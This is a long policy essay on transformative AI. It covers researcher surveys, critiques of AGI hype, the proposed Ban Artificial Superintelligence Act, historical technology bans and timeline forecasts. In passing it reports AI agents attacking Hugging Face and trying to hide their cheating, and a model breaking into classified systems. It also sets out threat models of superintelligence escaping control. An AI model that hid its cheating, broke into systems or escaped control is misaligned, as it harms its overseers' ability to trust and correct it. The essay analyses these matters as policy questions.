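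The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about (just over 55% answered those on reasoning), so the 76% figure is probably based on fewer than 475 people. We can't tell whether those who skipped the AGI questions were more or less sceptical than those who answered them.

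A bigger problem is that people have misinterpreted the number. Salvaggio's headline says most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, but the question was about a method and set no date. A researcher could think scaling will fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. TechSpot described the question as being about adding more computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". Researchers can also doubt scaling and still be alarmed about AI. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling were misplaced, but he is also one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could escape human control.

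AI Now cites another result from the same survey, in which 84% of respondents said the neural networks behind large models are insufficient to achieve AGI. This is good evidence against the claim, common among executives at the time, that companies already knew how to build AGI and only needed more chips. Salvaggio also cites the 77% who would prioritize designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. But that is a preference about what researchers should do, and someone who thought AGI was two years away might share it.

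Since then, the best models have become able to finish some tasks that take a person a week, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

None of this proves the 76% wrong. AGI still has no agreed definition. Developers have not only made the models of early 2025 bigger but also given them tools and set them to work in groups, and it is debatable whether that counts as a "current approach". But the survey predates these changes, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. Forecasts still differ by decades, and an official who finds Narayanan and Kapoor convincing holds a respectable view. However, she shouldn't cite the AAAI survey as evidence of when AGI will arrive, because it didn't ask about dates.

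### Who gains from the talk

AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will solve everything would justify any sacrifice made to build it. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's effects on the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, we should build more data centres now and let AGI deal with the climate later. AI Now objects that this leaves out the difficult parts of climate policy, such as political will and rebuilding people's homes.

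Talk of AGI also attracts money. Companies need enormous investment to keep enlarging their models, and investors offer more for the prospect of AGI than for a better chatbot. The scientist Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, and by March 2025 his new company was worth $30 billion. AI Now says that people who warn of catastrophe also help attract investment, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. It says the people most vocal about the danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

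That last accusation goes too far. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the resulting boom made other people worry. On that account, the warnings are mostly a result of the boom. They may still have brought in some extra money, but AI Now would have to show how much.

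AI Now has a stronger argument when it says that the companies benefit from claims about AGI, but those claims could still be true. Officials should therefore discount what Amodei and Altman say about AGI and rely more on tests that outsiders can run.

People can distrust AI companies without dismissing the danger. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a statement by Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, that we can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say". Greer still wants people to believe them when they say the technology is dangerous, and calls for strict regulation.

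### What governments did when they believed it

AI Now's most serious charge is against governments. Ball and others hope that officials who believe in AGI will prepare for it. AI Now looks at what such officials have done in office and finds that the US government, under both Biden and Trump, made itself the "chief enabler" of the companies. It used public investment and executive authority, and held back from regulating, to push American firms ahead of their competitors in a race to AGI. The evidence AI Now cites includes the Buchanan interview and Trump's order, from his first week back in office, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

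A sincere official can come to oppose rules that slow domestic AI companies. If AGI decides which country leads the world, and another company or country will build it anyway, then any such rule seems to help China. An official who thinks AGI is dangerous can reach much the same conclusion, because she doesn't want China to have a dangerous technology. AI Now says that this logic lies behind increasingly aggressive export controls. The race also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their constituents, as though they had no control over what happens.

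Belief in AGI can also become a reason to dismantle things that work. Klein described in his interview a general feeling that government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. AI Now sees the same feeling in the debates about DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to the civil service. If AGI is about to make all the discoveries, there seems to be little reason to keep funding public research. AI Now complains that nobody has to show how AGI would replace a cancer institute, whereas people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how they would work.

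AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a historical precedent. In the 1980s the Reagan administration worried that Japan would dominate AI, and hoped for new military capabilities. It spent a billion dollars on the initiative, which failed to meet even its own goals. AI Now stresses that the government was betting on more computing power and data, as companies are now.

This should worry anyone persuaded by the case for planning. Ball can reply that he asked for serious thought, and Fist and colleagues that they ruled out measures that would handicap more cautious companies and countries. But a minister who convinces her cabinet that AGI is coming doesn't control what the cabinet does with the idea. It is easier to persuade colleagues that their country must build AGI first than to win their support for an audit regime, and the companies will be happy to help her argue for building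 it first.

AI Now doesn't show that belief in AGI was the main cause of the race. Governments also subsidise shipyards and car factories, without any apocalyptic beliefs about them. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) explains Trump's enthusiasm for AI by the competition with China, the building of data centres and power plants, the executives competing for his attention, and a booming stock market, without mentioning machines that match human minds. If those factors are enough to drive the race, a minister who keeps quiet about AGI will not slow it, and will have given up one of the arguments for developing AI carefully.

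The sensible response is to include the warning in the plan. A memo telling the cabinet that AGI may arrive within ten years should also list what the government will not do in anticipation, such as exempting data centres from environmental rules or cutting research budgets. Otherwise, the companies' allies in cabinet will be the first to use the memo to argue for such measures.

### Whether attention to AGI crowds out present harms

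In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question had already reached the White House and Downing Street. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* records a similar view from a House of Lords committee, which said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

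Salvaggio uses the term "generality debt" for putting off a decision in the hope that a more general machine will make it for us. He and AI Now also think talk of AGI sidelines people. Labour unions have little say in these discussions, even though the people building AGI mostly agree that they want to transform labour. AI Now fears that people will treat AI specialists as experts on everything. It cites a paper in *Nature* that claimed an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then pointed out systematic errors that a specialist in their field would have recognised.

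Researchers can test the claim about distraction, unlike the dispute over what intelligence is. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read about harms such as bias and misinformation, another read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

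Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. If doomsday stories distract individual readers from present harms, people who have just read them should rate those harms lower than the control group.

The doomsday headlines made people more worried about doomsday, raising their rating of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

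One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value for the drop was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, but it makes the finding less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests.

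The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers a plausible explanation in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*: a person who starts to worry about one danger from AI tends to become more receptive to the others. Gilardi drew a modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

But the experiments tested individual readers, while the critics worry mainly about institutions. Five headlines are not much like three years of news coverage, and the participants were volunteers on a research website. More importantly, a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a regulator with twelve inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, accepts that the result counts against a simple distraction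 effect in individuals, but says that questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

To show that doomsday talk draws effort away from present harms, critics would have to establish more than they usually do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises three questions about each alleged effect of such talk, including hype and investment: whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it diverts effort from present harms. If an agency opened an office for catastrophic AI risks and its discrimination unit shrank in the same year, we would still need to know whether the money moved from one to the other, or whether a government that dislikes regulation cut the unit anyway. Someone could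 check this in budgets and staffing records, and officials would learn more from that than from another survey of the public.

Until someone does, an official can protect herself by giving planning for transformative AI its own small budget, without reassigning any inspectors.

### Trump's "hoax" is a different argument

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, President Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity is a "HOAX". According to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), he added that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Basu reports that he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. David Sacks, an influential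 Trump adviser on AI, had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, offered a milder reading, saying the president meant that people were not "all going to be dead in 10 years". That is at least a prediction, and many researchers would think it probably correct. But they aren't perpetrating a hoax when they say there is some risk. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

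Trump and the scholars also dismiss different things. AI Now doubts that the companies can deliver what they promise. Trump believes they can, and has written that AI and data centres will be a greater engine of economic development than oil or the internet. He dismisses only the danger, so his view is close to the companies' sales pitch, which AI Now wants governments to stop believing.

Trump also infers a conspiracy behind the warnings. He asked when the leaders of an industry have ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is fair, and it is awkward for people who think all talk of danger is marketing, because the executives are asking for regulation that could cost them a great deal. But the executives might simply be worried, or they might expect the rules to hurt their smaller competitors more.

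If we discount the views of people with something to gain, we have to do so on both sides. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. Jensen Huang, who also calls the risks overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Their financial interests don't make them wrong either.

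They differ in what they want officials to do next. Trump's dismissal is a reason to leave the companies alone. AI Now wants governments to deal with AI that already affects people, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to build resilience. A minister persuaded by AI Now might well cancel the memo on transformative AI, but she would then need her two analysts to find out why the benefits program keeps rejecting valid claims.

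## The case for prohibiting it

Prohibitionists believe the AI companies might succeed in building transformative AI, and they want governments to stop them. A minister who agreed would ask her lawyers to draft a ban rather than commission a memo on the tax base, because losing control of AI would harm a country more than losing income-tax revenue.

Supporters of prohibition want to ban superintelligence, which is a narrower target than transformative AI because a system could take over most desk jobs without being superintelligent. The main American bill covers more than superintelligence, partly by design and partly because of its wording.

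### The argument for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the shortest version of this case in October 2025 as the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump.

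Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, set out a fuller argument in Persuasion, an online magazine, in June 2026. It runs roughly like this:

1. The leading companies are openly trying to build AI that is vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous, and able to overpower a country's security forces.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and AI's abilities are growing much faster than the research on controlling them.
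3. If people lost control, they could not get it back, and they might all die.
4. Even if one company solved the problem, it could not stop a less careful company or country from going ahead.
5. Governments should therefore forbid anyone to build superintelligence, both in their own law and by international agreement.

The companies' statements support the first step. Miotti quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company", although Altman has also called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

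For the second step, Miotti explains that engineers grow a modern AI system from huge amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and even they can't read the result. He cites Dario Amodei's estimate that we understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. But people can safely use things they don't understand. Doctors have given patients general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how they work. They learned the safe doses by trial and error, and some patients died in the process.

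Trial and error works only if someone survives the errors, so the argument depends heavily on the third step. A doctor can stop using a bad anaesthetic because the drug cannot resist. Miotti argues that nuclear weapons are likewise tools, whereas a superintelligence could pursue its own objectives. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence before one exists, and sceptics such as Mueller deny that machines would develop their own aims.

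Senator Bernie Sanders defends a ban without claiming to be sure that AI is dangerous. In a speech to the Senate in December, he granted that experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is a good reason for a ban if the ban itself is safe, but a ban could leave us in danger if it let a less careful country build superintelligence first.

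The fourth step explains why Miotti wouldn't be satisfied with research alone. He isn't satisfied with testing either. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computers, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. Miotti thinks such reviews fall far short, because the companies are trying to build something much more dangerous than a cyberweapon. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September article for *Time*, Miotti (2026) told governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

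The Statement's demand for public support needs a separate justification from the arguments above, namely that people should have a say before anyone changes their lives so much. Under that demand, a superintelligence would remain illegal if scientists agreed it was safe but the public still didn't want it. Someone worried only about extinction has no reason to insist on that.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

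Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have turned the idea into a bill, which Sanders announced on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, incorrectly reported that he introduced it that day. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was not yet public.

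Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence ban on 23 September, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill had no number yet. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Both versions were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

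Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to revive the bill in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that he will then have a Senate majority behind him. Sanders sits with the Democrats, who will hold that majority, but many of them may not want this bill. Trump could also veto it. Sanders's declaration in December that AI is a "national emergency" had no legal force, because only a president can declare one.

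The bill would do five main things.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, though Congress could later repeal the law. The bill counts an AI system as superintelligent if it outperforms people across most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

**It would pause work on advanced AI.** Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end once a new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by not hiring anyone, and one who disliked the pause could end it sooner by staffing the department quickly and having it write weak rules.

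A proposed US bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which seems to assume that the superintelligence would cooperate.

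**It would punish violators severely.** People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their assets and their authorisation to operate. A court could also force them to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

**It would make a worldwide ban a goal of American policy.** The new department and the State Department would seek international agreements, and the government would use tools such as export controls to keep others from building superintelligence.

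Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also warns about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wants "a more measured approach".

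### Would it ban AI that already exists?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition during September. Their one-page summary from the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has the broader version. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a rival bill that would require companies to submit advanced AI for federal evaluation, uses similar words but adds further requirements.

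| Text | How well the AI must perform | How widely | Anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | "match or exceed" people | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | No |
| Their bill as introduced, 23 September | Exceed people | Most domains or tasks | No |
| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* | "match or exceed" people | "most domains or tasks" | Yes, including long autonomous work in open-ended settings |

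The wording of 3 September probably covers existing systems. If "human" means an ordinary adult, the best models already match human performance at writing, translation, mathematics and programming, arguably a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI usually means something close to matching people across a broad range of tasks, so if Brockman was right, OpenAI had just released a superintelligence as Sanders and Casar defined it. Their definition also included any system that someone could "easily" modify to perform this well, so a company couldn't avoid it just by leaving out a useful tool.

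The revised wording is harder to apply to today's models, but not impossible. A defence lawyer could cite *A Definition of AGI*, whose ten domains include long-term memory, where GPT-5 did badly, or Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A prosecutor could choose a different list of domains, or compare the model with an average adult instead of a professional, because nobody has agreed what "most" is a fraction of. Current models fall outside the bill if it means skilled professionals and their whole jobs, but some may fall inside if it means average adults and tasks with a checkable answer. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a bill with 20-year sentences needs to specify which people and tasks it means.

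The clause about disempowering humanity has also changed. In the early summary, it included "undermining the U.S. government". The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only overthrowing it, which is a much higher bar. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency, saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A model that can do that could arguably undermine a government.

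Existing models are more likely to fall under a different clause. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. Unless the department interpreted "deceive" narrowly, it could find that most good chatbots have the capacity to deceive.

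The pause would be the first provision to affect the companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice the threshold of 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so every company at the frontier would have to stop however the courts interpreted "superintelligence". The vague definition would matter more later, once the department began granting charters. The threshold may also become outdated. Dean Ball recalls in Hyperdimensional that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have written similar numbers into law, and that they were out of date before the governor vetoed it.

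### Rivals, enforcement and lost benefits

Opponents of a ban usually bring up China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead "by a lot". Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan, an arch-conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist.

The comparison supports negotiating, but it gives less support to the order of steps Sanders proposes. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, and each kept his missiles until the other had signed. Under Sanders's bill, American companies would stop first. If Trump is right about the size of the lead, the country could stop for some months without losing it, but a permanent ban that China never joined would eventually eliminate any lead.

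Miotti thinks other countries would join because no government wants anyone, itself included, to build something that could overpower its security forces. This would convince only governments that accept his claim that they could not control such a system. A leader who expects to control it will see it as a prize, as Trump does. Diplomats would therefore have to agree that it can't be controlled before they could agree on a ban, and companies in both countries would be telling them that it can.

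Prohibitionists can argue that a ban would be easier to enforce than people often assume, because making advanced AI requires a large industrial supply chain and a few firms control much of it. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines used to make them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

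Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is training a superintelligence or forecasting the weather. An agreement would need inspectors, or chips that report what they are doing, to tell the difference. The verifiable data centre that Fist and colleagues recommend would be a good place to work out how to do this.

Miotti's own forecast raises a bigger difficulty. He expects algorithms and chips to improve so much that, within a few years, small groups might be able to build superintelligence with too little equipment for anyone to notice. He offers this as a reason to act now, but it is also a reason to doubt that a permanent ban could last, because the authorities would be enforcing it with methods he expects to stop working. An early ban might slow the improvement, but it is more realistic to think of it as delaying superintelligence than as permanently preventing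 it.

Copying makes enforcement harder still. Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical* that, in the week of Sanders's speech, Amazon released Ergo, a large model that people can modify and run on their own hardware. If someone later found a cheap way to make such a model much more capable, no department could recall all the copies.

A ban would also do harm even if everyone obeyed it. If a superintelligence would have found a cure for some cancer in 2035, the people who die of that cancer in 2036 will not know that the ban kept the cure from them. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is evidence for his point, because it transformed the prediction of protein structures and took far less computing power to train than the bill's threshold. But researchers increasingly use general models for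 science as well, and the pause would stop companies from developing better ones.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, acknowledges that the loss would be substantial. He says superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If a disaster would be permanent and waiting would only delay the benefits, waiting looks sensible even to optimists, though less so to people who are already ill and may not live to see those benefits.

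### Does the future unfold by show of hands?

Ball sees prohibition as one of two ways to "brush off" the prospect of transformative AI, the other being to deny it. He says he sympathises with the wish to prohibit it and no longer feels hostile towards that wish. But he thinks prohibition can't work because "the future does not unfold by show of hands, not even in a democracy".

Miotti thinks companies may soon build the most dangerous machine in history and has drawn up a way to catch them, so Ball's charge of brushing off the prospect doesn't fit him. Prohibitionists can reasonably say they take the prospect more seriously than Ball does, since he won't yet support costly rules in response to it. The charge does fit a legislator who votes for a ban and then stops thinking about what happens if it fails. Even with an international ban, Treasury analysts would need to know what the country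 would do if another government broke it.

Governments have sometimes restrained a technology for decades, which gives some reason to doubt Ball's predictions about AI. He argues that if governing AI comes down to a fight between the nation state and capital, capital will win, and that companies run by AI will set up elsewhere if the United States doesn't want them.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections deserve some of the credit, as do American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But governments were restricting a weapon that already existed, and the superpowers kept theirs. Miotti wants to go further and prevent anyone from building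 the first superintelligence.

The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is a better counterexample to Ball because companies were making money from them. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production has almost ended. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which offset some of their losses. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

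Governments have banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and no army has routinely used these lasers in war. But armies gave up little, since they already had many other ways to stop a soldier.

Prohibitions have also failed. At The Hague in 1899, European powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which aren't projectiles, and argued that it had kept to the agreement. Britain and France were soon using gas too. An AI company accused of building a system that exceeds people in "most" domains could likewise argue that its system falls outside the wording of a ban.

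The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. The treaty included no inspections, and Russia didn't admit to the programme until 1992.

Software has been especially hard to contain. The United States used to treat strong encryption as a munition that needed an export licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case, and the government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

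We can't infer from six cases how often bans succeed, and someone else could pick six that look better or worse. But they do show that Ball is wrong if he means that societies can't refuse a technology, though he is right if he means that voting against it isn't enough. Nuclear inspectors and atmospheric chemists had ways of catching cheats, while the signatories of the germ-weapons treaty did not. Like a nuclear bomb, superintelligence would for now take huge, visible factories to build. But a government might expect to gain more from it than Germany did from chlorine, and anyone who stole the finished model could copy it as easily as PGP.

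### A delay to 2040, or a speed limit

Some people who fear superintelligence want to postpone or slow it, not ban it permanently. *AI 2040*, by AI Futures, describes one way to do this, called Plan A. The group, which includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race between companies ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

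In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research completely. Governments then delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests each could destroy the others' AI hardware if the deal broke down.

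AI Futures recommends this but doesn't expect it to happen. It chose dates because a story needs them. It would like a deal sooner than those dates, since it thinks the companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

Unlike Sanders, the group wants humanity to reach superintelligence eventually, with several companies in several countries moving slowly together. It also warns that even if one company built a superintelligence that was proven safe and did exactly as it was told, the few people in command of the world's only such system could use it to take over. Opening up the research is meant to prevent this, but it would also teach everyone how to build powerful AI more cheaply, and Miotti fears terrorists will learn how. With that knowledge so widespread, Plan A would need very tight control of chips.

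The scenario format is useful in itself. AI Futures thinks most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Sanders's bill would be a good one to test this way. The writer would have to explain how it becomes law under Trump, who staffs the department, and why China stops, which Plan A has to explain too.

Amodei would not prohibit any level of AI ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two depend on rivals cooperating, and companies that agree to slow down may violate competition law.

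Amodei was more specific on 30 November, when, according to Phillips, he wrote that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, which drew immediate criticism from the industry.

A speed limit is easier to enforce than a ban, because an inspector can check a 14-day wait without knowing what superintelligence is. But the delays are short. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July, so a 14-day wait would have left hardly any time to respond. If Miotti is right that no method of control is in sight, slower progress helps only if researchers find one in the extra time. Sanders, whom Stan quotes, compares the industry to a car speeding toward a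 cliff and thinks the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would let companies pass each threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, their proposal would stop developers until someone shows that it is safe to continue. Under the Statement, scientists in general would decide what counts as safe, and the public would also have to agree. Altman and Brockman call for shared safety standards, but a government that adopted their proposal would still have to decide who sets them.

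## How likely it is, and how likely it must be to justify real costs

An official deciding whether to pay for a ban, a speed limit or a memo on the tax base will want to know how likely transformative AI is. Forecasters' dates for it differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. The official also needs to know how likely it must be to justify a particular measure's cost, which forecasters rarely estimate.

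### Forecasts of different things

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a panel of AI experts expected in April and May. It also covers superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary questions about world events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, has questions on a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. The Decoder describes what the weaker kind must do, and Longterm Wiki summarises the tests for the stronger.

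| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI on sale that beats a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo in April | An "automated coder": an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 | – |
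| Metaculus, weaker kind, autumn 2026 | One system that can, among other things, solve SAT maths questions from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, stronger kind, autumn 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, has robotic skills and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

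A system could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Software that made every programmer at OpenAI redundant would count as an automated coder, but it would not meet the experts' definition if it was only mediocre at tax law. That definition does not cover physical work, while the stronger Metaculus question requires robotics. Even within one survey, different wording can shift the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

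The panel's forecast that AGI is as likely as not by 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives only an 80% chance of that. The overall chance is therefore roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Strictly, the experts were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed.

The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI. It used a scale on which electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. This is probably the most direct answer to the official's question, though the averages don't show how much individual forecasts varied. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between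 experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project gives a simple version of its forecasting method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo thinks they work at twice their old speed, a gain of 100%. He estimates that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times the old speed, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

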